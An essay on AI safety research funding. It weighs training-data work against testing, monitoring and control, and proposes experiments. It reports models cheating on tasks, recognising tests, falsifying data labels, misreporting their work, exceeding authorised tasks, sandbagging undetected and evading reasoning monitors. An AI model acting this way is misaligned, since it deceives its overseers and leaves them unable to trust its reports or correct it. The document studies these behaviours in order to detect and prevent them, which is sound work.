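The estimates range from less than two working days to almost seven weeks of full-time work. Each way of counting the attempts in which the model cheated has an obvious fault. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes treats the ability to break a test as the ability to do the job. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

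METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable fallback, but METR had to rely partly on assumptions about earlier models to judge what the test was supposed to measure.

METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's fairly open misconduct, because this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. METR warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testing before release can't rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change any of its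 conclusions.

### When the model recognises the test

Astra came out ten weeks later and did have fewer visible faults. OpenAI compared it with Sol on 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each model produce the last turn, with simulated tools. Astra's actions raised 34 flags for serious misconduct (0.063% of tasks) and Sol's raised 73 (0.135%).

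Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness more often than Sol's, in 9.6% of runs compared with 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models in real use. Astra's greater awareness doesn't by itself explain its better result, because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a test.

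Apollo Research found much higher rates of test awareness in six scenarios about deception and sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning effort. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that such low rates of misconduct are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The AI news site Transformer adds that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so the true rate of awareness may be higher.

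Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises, whatever it would do otherwise. If it passes all 1,000 tests but recognises 50.6% of them, only 494 are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.6%. That increase would be tolerable, but the problem is much worse if the model recognises precisely the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, perhaps because strong temptations look contrived. Passing every test then sets no useful limit on its failure rate in those scenarios, however many tests there are.

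A model can mention a test without behaving better because of it. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" only for cases in which a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. Another model looks for these cases by reading the written reasoning. This method can't prove what caused the behaviour, and it misses any reasoning the model didn't write down.

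Evaluation awareness probably also comes partly from training. A model may recognise a test because it has read about similar ones or because it practised on many artificial tasks during RL. OpenAI found that Astra reasoned slightly more about grading and monitoring as training progressed, by an amount that varied between datasets. To reduce such reasoning, a developer would therefore have to find out which data or rewards encourage it.

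### Test results that changed decisions

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from good test results much more than the evidence from bad ones. If a model misbehaves even though it may suspect a test, testers still have good evidence of a problem.

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal's original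 report did not identify them.

This is the best recent argument for funding tests. The tests exposed the problem before the public could use the model, and nobody had to trace it to particular documents or rewards first. Tests had also influenced OpenAI's plans in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after internal evaluations of the first Astra model, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI then expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Its definition of "critical" includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

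However, a failed test doesn't show why the model failed. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports one improvement in the model, which was less inclined to give up on hard tasks. A more persistent agent has more opportunities to overstep its instructions, so the improvement and the failure may have the same cause, but none of the reports establishes this. To find the cause, OpenAI would probably have to examine the model's training, including its data.

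The decision also shows only that the tests caught this model. It gives no estimate of how many problems they miss.

### Oversight

In oversight, people or other models review what a model does, during training or in use, and correct or stop it. This works whatever causes a model to misbehave, as long as the misbehaviour leaves evidence that reviewers can see and recognise.

Reviewers can look at a model's written reasoning, its actions, or both. To measure how well this works, OpenAI tests a monitor on questions OpenAI already knows the answers to, such as whether the model cheated. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. If the two shares are multiplied, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

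Monitors that read only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths. Astra often wrote little or no reasoning, and what it wrote tended to leave out the evidence the monitor needed. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra reasoned at greater length. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

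In one set of health questions, the testers added material to the prompt that shifted Astra's answers. Astra's reasoning justified the answers on grounds that looked independent of this material, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed its influence. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the material more often than Sol's did. Written reasoning therefore does not always reveal more about what influenced a model than the final answer does.

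A model's actions alone are often enough to reveal highly destructive behaviour, but they are much less useful for detecting deliberately poor work, because the errors look like honest mistakes.

Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI measured this by instructing models to write their reasoning only in lowercase, for example, or to avoid certain words. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model with this control might also be able to hide what a monitor is looking for. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests do not show that it would try to avoid detection in ordinary use.

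OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. If that is right, misconduct that requires long written reasoning should remain visible. But Astra can do much more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer a version with reasoning switched off.

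Oversight that reads a model's reasoning also depends on the model keeping a habit it learned from human text. OpenAI reports that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during RL, unlike in earlier models, although the company is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to the reasoning. The cause of the increase is still unknown, but it suggests that later training may unintentionally change how a model uses written reasoning.

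Fortune (2026) reports a separate concern about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which can process information repeatedly through the same layers before writing the next token. OpenAI is quite confident that this architecture didn't cause the change in Astra's control over its reasoning. The experts Fortune interviewed were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until humans could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

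Training history also affects the reviewers, because many of them are models. OpenAI used Sol to monitor Astra in these tests. Two models from one company may have learned from much of the same data, so the monitor could miss the other model's mistakes. A person, or a model from another developer, would be less likely to miss them.

OpenAI expects that it will soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misconduct if later models decline in the same way. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity. These monitors would not need readable reasoning, but developers would need to know which internal patterns indicate deception. The same problem makes interpretability audits partly dependent on early training.

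### Control

Control limits the harm a model could do, whatever its motives, by restricting and monitoring it, so good dispositions from early training don't have to last. But the restrictions must be strong enough for the model's actual abilities, which developers estimate through tests. METR's three time horizons for Sol show how uncertain such an estimate can be. A model could also do badly on them on purpose, as Astra did without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to. Developers who believed such a result would make the restrictions too weak.

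Training data can affect control through the information it gives a model. A restriction that was adequate for one model may be weaker against a successor trained on more text about how developers supervise their models. If developers relied on filtering out such text, control would depend on training history.

Restricting an agent also makes it less useful. Without access to email, code or the internet, an agent can do little damage, but it can't do most of the work that customers want. As companies give agents more access, they need restrictions that block harmful actions and allow acceptable ones, which raises the same difficulties as oversight.

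OpenAI's recent practice suggests that control is necessary but that the company doesn't regard it as enough. The Hugging Face incident centred on difficult hacking evaluations, so even measuring a dangerous ability can be unsafe if containment fails. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes slowing down to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. For Astra, the company tightened isolation and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It also extended monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, which it says takes significant compute.

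OpenAI describes alignment as the primary way to prevent misconduct and monitoring as an additional layer. Wide deployment therefore depends on how well a model's good conduct generalises, and so possibly on its early training too.

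## Dividing money and people between the two kinds of strategy

OpenAI adjusts its models' training data and also tests, monitors and confines the finished models. Large funders can support both kinds of work too, but they have to decide how much to give each. For short, call history-dependent strategies data work and test-based strategies test work. A funder can work out the division in five steps:

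1. Estimate p, the probability that training history stays predictive.
2. Estimate what each kind of work is worth if it does and if it doesn't.
3. Judge how quickly returns diminish as spending grows.
4. Check whether the two kinds of work help or hinder each other.
5. Adjust for who can do the work.

### Estimating the inputs

The probability p needs a definition that someone can check later. A funder might define it as the probability that a difference in behaviour created before post-training keeps at least half its size after the RL that leading developers use in 2028. The half and the year are arbitrary, but writing them down keeps people from changing the definition as results come in. A looser definition, such as "early data still matters", would be met even if a model kept only a faint familiarity with particular documents.

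The right value of p also depends on which systems the funder has in mind. A funder persuaded by Byrnes's argument about endless self-updating would set p low for a superintelligence but could still set it high for next year's models. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, already plans separately for different futures. Most of its AI teams hedge across timelines, while one team works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A funder who plans this way should do the calculation once for each future. Data filtering also needs a separate p, because gaps in a model's knowledge can last even when its dispositions change.

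In the second step, value again means the gain over the same training pipeline without the work. Comparing finished models may miss some of that gain. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a poor starting point could pick up a misaligned goal early in post-training, realise that it is being trained, and behave well only to protect that goal. A model that began closer to the intended values would have less opportunity to acquire such a goal, even if the two models scored the same at the end. Tice and colleagues left this idea for future work, so it deserves only a little weight.

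A funder can judge how quickly returns diminish by looking at the projects it nearly supported. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants. If the reviewers thought the 70th proposal was nearly as good as the 50th, extra money would have achieved almost as much per pound as the money they spent.

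Returns also fall when there is nobody to hire. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact. Its largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $52 million of the sum depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute it needs. Where people are this scarce, the funder should divide researchers' time, rather than money, between the two kinds of strategy.

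### A worked example

Suppose the value of each kind of work grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice as much good. If training data keeps predicting behaviour, data work is worth 10 times the square root of spending and test work 6 times. If it doesn't, data work is worth 1 times the square root and test work 8 times. These numbers are invented, on the assumption that data work loses most of its value when early effects fade and that tests become somewhat more useful because developers have less other evidence.

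Averaging over the two possibilities gives an expected value for data work, d, and for test work, t:

d = 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

t = 6p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 2p.

If data work gets a share x of the budget, the total value is proportional to d√x + t√(1 − x). This is highest when the last dollar does equal good on both sides, which happens at

x = d² / (d² + t²).

Each kind of work gets a share of the money and people proportional to the square of its expected value. The rule applies to any number of agendas whose returns grow with the square root of their resources, so an agenda that depends only partly on training data continuing to predict behaviour, such as interpretability audits, can have its own estimate of expected value.

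| Probability that history stays predictive | Expected value of data work | Expected value of test work | Best share for data work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 38% |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 55% |

Moderate errors in p cause only small losses. A funder who gave 38% to data work would lose about 2% of the achievable value if the right probability was 0.3, and less than that if it was 0.7. Refusing to split loses much more. At p = 0.5, giving everything to test work loses 21%.

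### Why uncertainty alone doesn't justify a split

Suppose that returns are constant, so that twice the money always does twice as much good. A small donor is roughly in this position, because a few thousand dollars won't noticeably change what the next dollar achieves. The donor should then give everything to whichever kind of work has the higher expected value. Data work has an expected value of 1 + 9p and test work 8 − 2p, so the donor should choose test work if p is below 7/11, about 0.64, and data work if p is above it.

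At p = 0.5 this donor is as uncertain as possible, but should still give everything to test work. A funder with square-root returns who was certain that history stays predictive would put 26% into test work, because of diminishing returns alone. Uncertainty affects the split only by changing the expected values.

A funder who especially wants to avoid the worse outcome has another reason to divide the money. With constant returns, putting 18% into data work gives the same result whether or not training data continues to predict behaviour. But this split gives a lower average result than the best allocation at almost every value of p, and one funder among several needs it less because the others' choices already spread the field's risk.

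How quickly returns diminish therefore deserves as much attention as p. The more slowly they diminish, the closer the best division comes to putting everything into one kind of work. Under square-root returns, doubling the spending on one kind raises its value by 41%. If doubling raised it by 74% instead, the best share for data work would fall from 38% to 23% at p = 0.5 and rise from 55% to 62% at p = 0.7.

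### Changing the invented values

Each row below changes one of the four values and keeps the other three fixed. The last column gives the probability at which a small donor facing constant returns would switch to data work.

| Change to the example | Best data share at p = 0.3 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.7 | Small donor switches at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 38% | 55% | 0.64 |
| Data work is worth 5, not 10, if history stays predictive | 8% | 16% | 25% | Never |
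| Data work is worth 3, not 1, if it doesn't | 32% | 46% | 59% | 0.56 |
| Data work does harm (−2) if it doesn't | 4% | 25% | 48% | 0.71 |
| Test work is worth 4, not 8, if history doesn't stay predictive | 39% | 55% | 65% | 0.43 |

Each change has a plausible reason. Data work might be worth only 5 if developers can get most of the benefit from more fine-tuning examples, as the results for one of Li and colleagues' two models suggest. It might still be worth 3 after dispositions wash out if much of the money goes to filtering. It does harm if it leads developers to cut back on human review. Test work might lose half its value if models usually recognise tests.

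At p = 0.5, these changes move the best share from 16% to 55%, about as far as changing p from 0.3 to 0.7 does. It is therefore probably a mistake to spend months on whether early effects survive and only an afternoon on estimating what they are worth. The value estimates are also easier to improve than the estimate of p, because a developer can use an existing model to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to match the effect of a set of synthetic documents.

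### When one kind of work changes the value of the other

Data work can make tests less informative, which the example leaves out by treating the two kinds of work as separate. Training on documents about AI safety might make a model more aware that it is being evaluated, and OpenAI did not control for this in its midtraining experiment. OpenAI's researchers are also concerned that making alignment more prominent to a model could make the model harder to monitor.

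The documents make both concerns plausible. One example in OpenAI's post is an outline for a film in which an AI monitor in a secure data centre reviews code written by another AI. The outline mentions "untrusted monitoring", a control technique that uses a possibly misaligned model as the monitor. A text meant to teach honest conduct can therefore also teach a model how developers supervise models like it. A developer could avoid this by writing documents about honest conduct that don't explain how models are monitored.

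Data work can also protect oversight. Developers sometimes fine-tune models on examples that include well-behaved written reasoning. This can improve conduct, but it also teaches the model what acceptable reasoning looks like, which may make its reasoning less informative to a monitor. Li and colleagues found that, for both Qwen models, training on documents about a specification and then fine-tuning on answers alone worked better than fine-tuning on answers with reasoning but no documents. They suggest that the method might help to keep reasoning open to monitoring, though they didn't test whether monitors caught more.

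Research on training data also produces models that are useful for testing interpretability methods. Tice and colleagues released a set of models that differ only in their training data about AI. A team with a new interpretability method can use them to check whether the method detects a known difference, which nobody can do with a commercial model whose training data is secret.

Suppose the two kinds of work interfere, so that an even split loses about 11% of its value and more lopsided splits lose less. The best share for data work at p = 0.5 then falls from 38% to 29%. If the two kinds help each other by the same amount instead, the best share rises from 38% to 42%. Interference makes hedging less attractive because the loss is larger when the funder divides support more evenly.

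#### Two safeguards that fail together

People often multiply the failure rates of two safeguards. If good early data fails to prevent misconduct in 25% of dangerous situations, and an audit misses 35% of misconduct, then misconduct should get past both in about 9% of dangerous situations. This estimate is correct only if the two safeguards fail independently.

Suppose instead that both depend on training history, which has a 50% chance of staying predictive. If it does, the data fails in 5% of situations and the audit misses 20% of those failures, so 1% gets through. If it doesn't, the data fails in 45% and the audit misses 50%, so 22.5% gets through. The average failure rates are still 25% and 35%, but almost 12% gets past both on average. Replacing the audit with a monitor that checks actions and misses 35% in either case would bring that back down to 9%.

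When two audits or monitors perform equally well on average, a developer who already relies on early data should prefer the one that doesn't need early effects to last. Otherwise, the early data and the audit or monitor could fail together if those effects fade. Shared failures can also have other causes, such as when a monitor and an agent are built on the same base model, or when a model recognises several tests.

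### Who can do the work

Only the companies that train leading models can change those models' training data, and they rarely publish it. Outsiders can write datasets, train smaller models from scratch, continue training larger open models, and test whatever the companies release.

A well-supported group can train models from scratch. Each of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, which would be a little over three days on 256 chips. The researchers used donated computing time. At $35,000 a model, it would cost about $700,000 to train all four main versions five times each to see how much the results vary by chance.

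Geodesic Research is now moving from full pretraining to midtraining. *Announcing Geodesic Research* gives two reasons. Midtraining had worked well enough in the group's own experiments, and it lets the group start from larger and more capable open models. Staff at the AI companies had also said they could more easily adopt a midtraining method than one that requires training a new model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers similarly chose midtraining because it is easier to test safely and so more likely to enter production.

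This makes sense for a group that wants companies to use its results. But if Minder and colleagues are right that some benefits appear only when training on the material starts early, the outside researchers best placed to confirm this will be working on something else. A funder that wants to know the full value of data work may have to pay for pretraining runs that no company plans to copy.

Access affects the value of a project as well as its cost. Geodesic Research has advisers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and it chooses simple methods that it can package and hand over. In an earlier appeal on the funding platform Manifund, Geodesic named two likely ways to fail: its results might not hold in larger models and more realistic tests, or the companies might never use them. The second risk reduces the value of outside data work even if p is 1. If a funder thinks there is a 40%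 chance that any company adopts a method, the 10 in the worked example becomes 4, not counting what the field learns from the attempt.

This discount applies less to outside testing, because a tester can publish a failure without the developer's agreement, and the public and regulators can act on it. But outside testing needs a different discount, because testers depend on developers for time and access.

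People may also be scarcer than computing time. When Geodesic sought $450,000 for six months, it already had about $500,000 worth of computing time from AISI and described staffing as its bottleneck. About $330,000 of the request was to pay three researchers, one of whom would pause a doctorate to join full-time, and the rest was to pay someone to run operations.

### What funders support now

No major funder publishes how it divides its money between data work and test work, so anyone who wants to know the field's current split has to work it out from individual grants.

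In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published a *Request for Proposals* that listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, including control evaluations, stress tests of alignment methods, and experiments on models that only pretend to be aligned. None of the 21 was about shaping a model's character through pretraining data. The closest were removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model and theoretical work on why models generalise as they do. The funder cautioned that the list reflected what its evaluators knew well and was not a ranking of the most important problems. The request also came out almost a year before Tice and colleagues' results.

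| Programme or grant | Sum and date | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: all technical AI safety, security and work to build the field | $168M in 2024, $351M in 2025, on track for over $1B in 2026 | Mixed, with no breakdown |
| Its grant to Resolution | $160M, 2026 | Theory and rigorous experiments, with no large training runs |
| Its grant to Redwood Research | Over $70M for two years, 2026 | Mostly test work, to judge by Redwood's research on control |
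| Its grant to Geodesic Research | Not published, 2026 | Data work |
| Open Philanthropy's call for proposals | About $40M planned, 2025 | Mostly test work and interpretability |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | £27M for 60 projects, February 2026 | Mixed, with no breakdown |

The large published sums mostly went to work that doesn't change early training data, but this is weak evidence about the overall split. The Geodesic grant could be large, and Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone but didn't itemise most of it in its post. None of these totals include what laboratories spend on their own training data.

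The UK government's *Alignment Project* is just as hard to classify. It lists two priorities: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and designing systems that don't attempt them. Control belongs to the first, but the second could include data work, reward design, or something else.

Two of the three projects that AISI describes in detail relate to training history but don't fit neatly into either class. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, partly so that the model doesn't pick up bad behaviour from human writing. A Stanford group is testing a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If that works, developers might be able to predict, and perhaps influence, which of several possible solutions training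 reaches, which would change how much the starting point matters.

UK AISI's Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the total reached £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, enough for a dataset or a few small pretraining runs. AISI said in February 2026 that applications for another round would open in the summer, but *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

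Smaller programmes also fund tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, following calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. One grant pays Apollo Research to build monitors that look for scheming from a model's outward behaviour.

Headcounts give another rough view. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) reports that its writers spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the topics. The survey's website estimates that one to ten people work full-time on how stories about AI shape the AI systems trained on them, and describes the funding as "Unclear, niche". It gives 10 to 100 for an agenda whose researchers include O'Brien and Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*. The first estimate predates Geodesic's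 expansion, but it suggests that work on how training text portrays AI started with very few people.

### Advice for different readers

#### A large funder

A funder that supplies much of the field's money should plan for how the whole field is divided between the two kinds of strategy. Coefficient Giving is expected to give about $1 billion in 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an independent list whose figures are often best guesses. The list's estimates for all the listed funders total roughly $1.8 billion, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving's choices therefore largely determine the split, and it will reach diminishing returns on both before any other funder does.

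Such a funder should support both kinds of work under almost any reasonable assumptions. In the worked example, data work gets between 16% and 55% of the money at p = 0.5, depending on the invented values. The funder could reasonably start by picking a share in that range and moving towards it as teams become able to use the money well. Returns would fall quickly if a small group had to spend 38% of a billion dollars before it was ready.

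Building up the smaller side early is useful because organisations need time to hire. Coefficient Giving argues that money received today is worth more to an organisation than money arriving in two years, and both it and Resolution expect a large increase in philanthropic funding. If little of the current money goes to data work, helping to start two or three more groups now would give later donors more groups to fund. Resolution's grant, which has a base sum and a conditional part, is a useful model. A data group could receive enough to build and test its method, then the rest once the method's effects had persisted through RL in a capable open model.

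Large funders could also label their grants by class and publish the totals. This costs almost nothing, and every smaller donor needs the figure.

#### A small donor

A small donor should usually choose one side, and the right choice can depend more on what others fund than on the donor's beliefs about RL. The switch at p = 0.64 holds only if an extra dollar goes equally far on both sides. If square-root returns apply to the whole field and data work gets only 10% of the money, an extra dollar goes much further there, and the donor should choose data work at any p above about 0.17. If data work gets 38%, a donor who puts p at 0.5 can choose either.

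No breakdown has been published, so the donor has to judge this from particular organisations, by asking what each would do with another $10,000 that it can't do now. At the spending rate in its Manifund appeal, Geodesic would have used that sum in about four days. It has since found a much larger backer, so an unfunded dataset or replication elsewhere may be a better use of a small donation. A donor without time to look can give to a fund that makes its own grants, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors and gave Geodesic seed money before the larger grant.

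#### A laboratory

Money is rarely the main constraint on an AI company's data work, since synthetic documents are cheap. The main constraints are engineers' time, possible losses of capability, and delays to a training run that many teams share. A company can therefore do data work and test work on the same model, and should judge each by what it adds to the other.

The company can start with midtraining, where changes are cheaper to reverse than in pretraining. Before using a set of documents in production, it should check whether they make the model better at recognising tests or harder to monitor. It should also keep a separate budget for tests and monitoring, so that nobody can use good results from data work to justify cutting them. If the agent and its monitor come from the same base model, adding a second monitor with different early training data is probably more useful than improving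 the first.

Companies can also make outside testers' work more useful by telling them, without releasing the corpus, whether the training data contained scenarios like those in the tests.

#### An individual researcher

When a researcher chooses between data work and test work, their relative skill usually matters more than the exact value of p, unless they are about equally good at both. In the worked example with constant returns, someone twice as productive at data work should choose it at any p above 0.3. Someone twice as productive at test work should choose test work at every p, even if history is certain to stay predictive.

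A data researcher who wants to change the corpus of a leading model has to work at the company that trains it, or persuade people who do. Coefficient Giving thinks that many staff at the leading companies could achieve more by starting their own projects, and it has launched a programme, Project Tailwind, to fund them. Leaving suits someone who builds tests or monitors better than someone who chooses pretraining data, who would lose access to the corpus that a grant can't replace.

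Researchers outside the companies can start with the materials Tice and colleagues released, which include the matched models, about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents and the test questions. Testing an audit method on those models takes far less compute than training new ones, and builds skills that remain useful whatever the evidence on training history shows. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists several sources of small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals between $5,000 and $200,000 but warns of delays, while projects on Manifund can receive money within days.

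## Experiments and review dates that should change the division

A funder who doesn't know whether training history will keep predicting behaviour can pay for an experiment before dividing the rest of the budget. The allocation example sets an upper limit on what such an experiment is worth.

### What an answer is worth

Take the allocation example with a budget of 100 and an even chance that history stays predictive. If d and t are again the values of data work and test work, the best split gives

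value = √(budget × (d² + t²)).

The best split of a budget B yields √(B(d² + t²)), where d is the value of data work and t is the value of the other kind. Without an experiment, the expected values are d = 5.5 and t = 7, and the best split yields 89.0. If a funder knew that training data would keep predicting behaviour (d = 10, t = 6), they would put 74% into data work and get 116.6. If they knew it wouldn't (d = 1, t = 8), they would put in 1.5% and get 80.6. The two cases are equally likely, so perfect knowledge yields 98.6 on average.

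The experiment uses a share c of the budget. The funder breaks even when 98.6 × √(1 − c) = 89.0, which gives c = 18.5%. Anyone with these estimates should spend at most that share on the experiment, even if its answer is certain to be correct.

Real experiments settle less because each one tests particular documents, models and RL tasks, and none can use the RL methods of 2028. Suppose an experiment is equally likely to give the right answer whichever answer is true.

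| Reliability of the experiment | p after each possible result | Average value | Most it is worth, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 or 0 | 98.6 | 18.5% |
| 90% | 0.9 or 0.1 | 95.2 | 12.6% |
| 80% | 0.8 or 0.2 | 92.5 | 7.4% |
| 70% | 0.7 or 0.3 | 90.6 | 3.4% |
| 60% | 0.6 or 0.4 | 89.4 | 0.9% |

An experiment that is 80% reliable is worth less than half as much as one that is 100% reliable, because the funder still has to hedge afterwards. For a small donor with constant returns, a 60% reliable experiment is worth nothing. It can raise p only to 0.6, and the donor would switch to data work at 0.64, so the donor would do the same thing after either result.

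It is usually worth waiting for a more reliable experiment, because a late answer keeps most of its value. If the funder has spent half the budget on the 38% hedge when a conclusive answer arrives, it can put the other half where it is then most useful and still get about three-quarters of the gain it would have had from knowing at the start.

### The experiment that would discriminate best

The best design compares models with opposed training histories through increasing amounts of RL:

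1. Train copies of one base model on documents about AI systems that behave well, documents about AI systems that behave badly, or unrelated documents.
2. Give all the copies the same short fine-tuning, so that they can use tools, and measure how differently they behave.
3. Give them identical RL and repeat the measurement each time the amount of RL has grown tenfold.
4. Do this for several model sizes, with more than one run per condition.
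5. Measure behaviour on agent tasks that look nothing like the documents.

Opposed histories matter because documents about AI can change a model regardless of how the AI in them behaves. OpenAI suspected this had happened in its own models. The unrelated documents show how much a model changes from extra training alone. The researchers should also mix in some of the model's earlier training data. O'Brien has been surprised by how often safety researchers skip this and then struggle with incoherent models that have forgotten what they knew.

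The first measurement has to come after the short fine-tuning, as the dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues illustrates. They trained one copy of the model on charter documents and another on the same amount of text about dispatchers who maximise profit. Before fine-tuning on the task, the charter copy followed the charter 33% of the time and the profit copy 19%, partly because they often failed to give a usable answer. After fine-tuning on examples that fitted both motives, the rates were 90% and 5%. The gap grew from 14 points to 85, a retention ratio of about 6, but this mostly reflects the models learning to do the task. A funder who prefers the later baseline should write it into the definition of p before results arrive.

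The RL tasks should reward honest and dishonest methods equally, since both sides of the debate expect early effects to shrink when misconduct earns more reward. A second set of runs should include a small share of tasks that reward misconduct by mistake, as commercial RL probably does. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the 85-point gap fell to 13 points when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit, and to 54 when 2% favoured the charter.

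### Reading the curves

Suppose the gap in good conduct starts at 40 percentage points. If it falls to 34, 32 and then 31 points after successive tenfold increases in RL, it is levelling off, which is evidence that early effects persist. If it falls to 28, 15 and then 3, early effects are disappearing.

Model size matters as much as the amount of RL. If the gap levels off in a model with 7 billion parameters but keeps shrinking in one with 120 billion, that is evidence that it washes out in the systems funders care about most. If the larger model keeps at least as much of the gap as the smaller one, there is some reason to expect the gap to persist in models larger than those tested.

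Researchers should report odds as well as percentages. Suppose one model's odds of behaving well are 9 to 1 and another's are even, so they behave well 90% and 50% of the time. If RL divides both odds by 100, the rates fall to 8% and 1%. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 7, but the first model's odds are still nine times the second's. RL has selected against good behaviour without erasing the difference between the two models' training histories. A funder would rightly see little practical benefit left in the data work, but should respond by fixing the reward. If the ratio between the two models' odds falls towards 1, fixing the reward may not restore the benefit.

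Researchers also need to take measurements during RL. On OpenAI's multiple-choice questions, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI first improved during RL and then got worse, which measurements from only the start and end would not have shown.

For skill, there is already a curve showing that pretraining results stay predictive as RL increases. Shen and colleagues ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL in chess. As RL compute rose ten-thousandfold, the rank correlation between a model's pretraining error and its later puzzle score strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. Nobody has published a comparable curve for conduct.

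Each of the 2026 studies covers part of the design. OpenAI's comes closest but tested only one model size. Tice and colleagues used no RL. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes, but used RL on the dispatch task at only one of those sizes. Geodesic Research is comparing several alignment methods applied before RL, according to a post by Young, who works on the project.

### Cheaper designs

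Tice and colleagues have already released models that cover three insertion points. A team could compare these insertion points by running RL on the models, without repeating pretraining. The models are too weak for long tasks with tools, so this would test persistence only on simple tasks.

A developer can test the effect of safety training by taking each model partway through reasoning RL, making two copies, and adding safety tasks to the rest of the training for one of them. The shared part of the training only has to be run once. If the documents help only the copies with safety tasks, OpenAI's decision to leave out safety training may explain much of its null result.

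To control for evaluation awareness, testers can write each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from real use. If models trained on documents about good AI do better only in the obvious version, the documents may have taught them to recognise tests. Comparing only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test takes less work but is less reliable, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

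#### Asking forecasters

The most direct test of whether history is predictive needs no new training. Two groups of forecasters receive a model's final objective and its test results, and one group also learns what the model was trained on. Both groups then forecast the model's behaviour in untested situations. If the informed group's forecasts have a clearly lower average squared error, history is predictive in the sense defined at the start. A company could run this test on a commercial model without publishing the training corpus, by letting a few outsiders read a description of the corpus under a confidentiality agreement.

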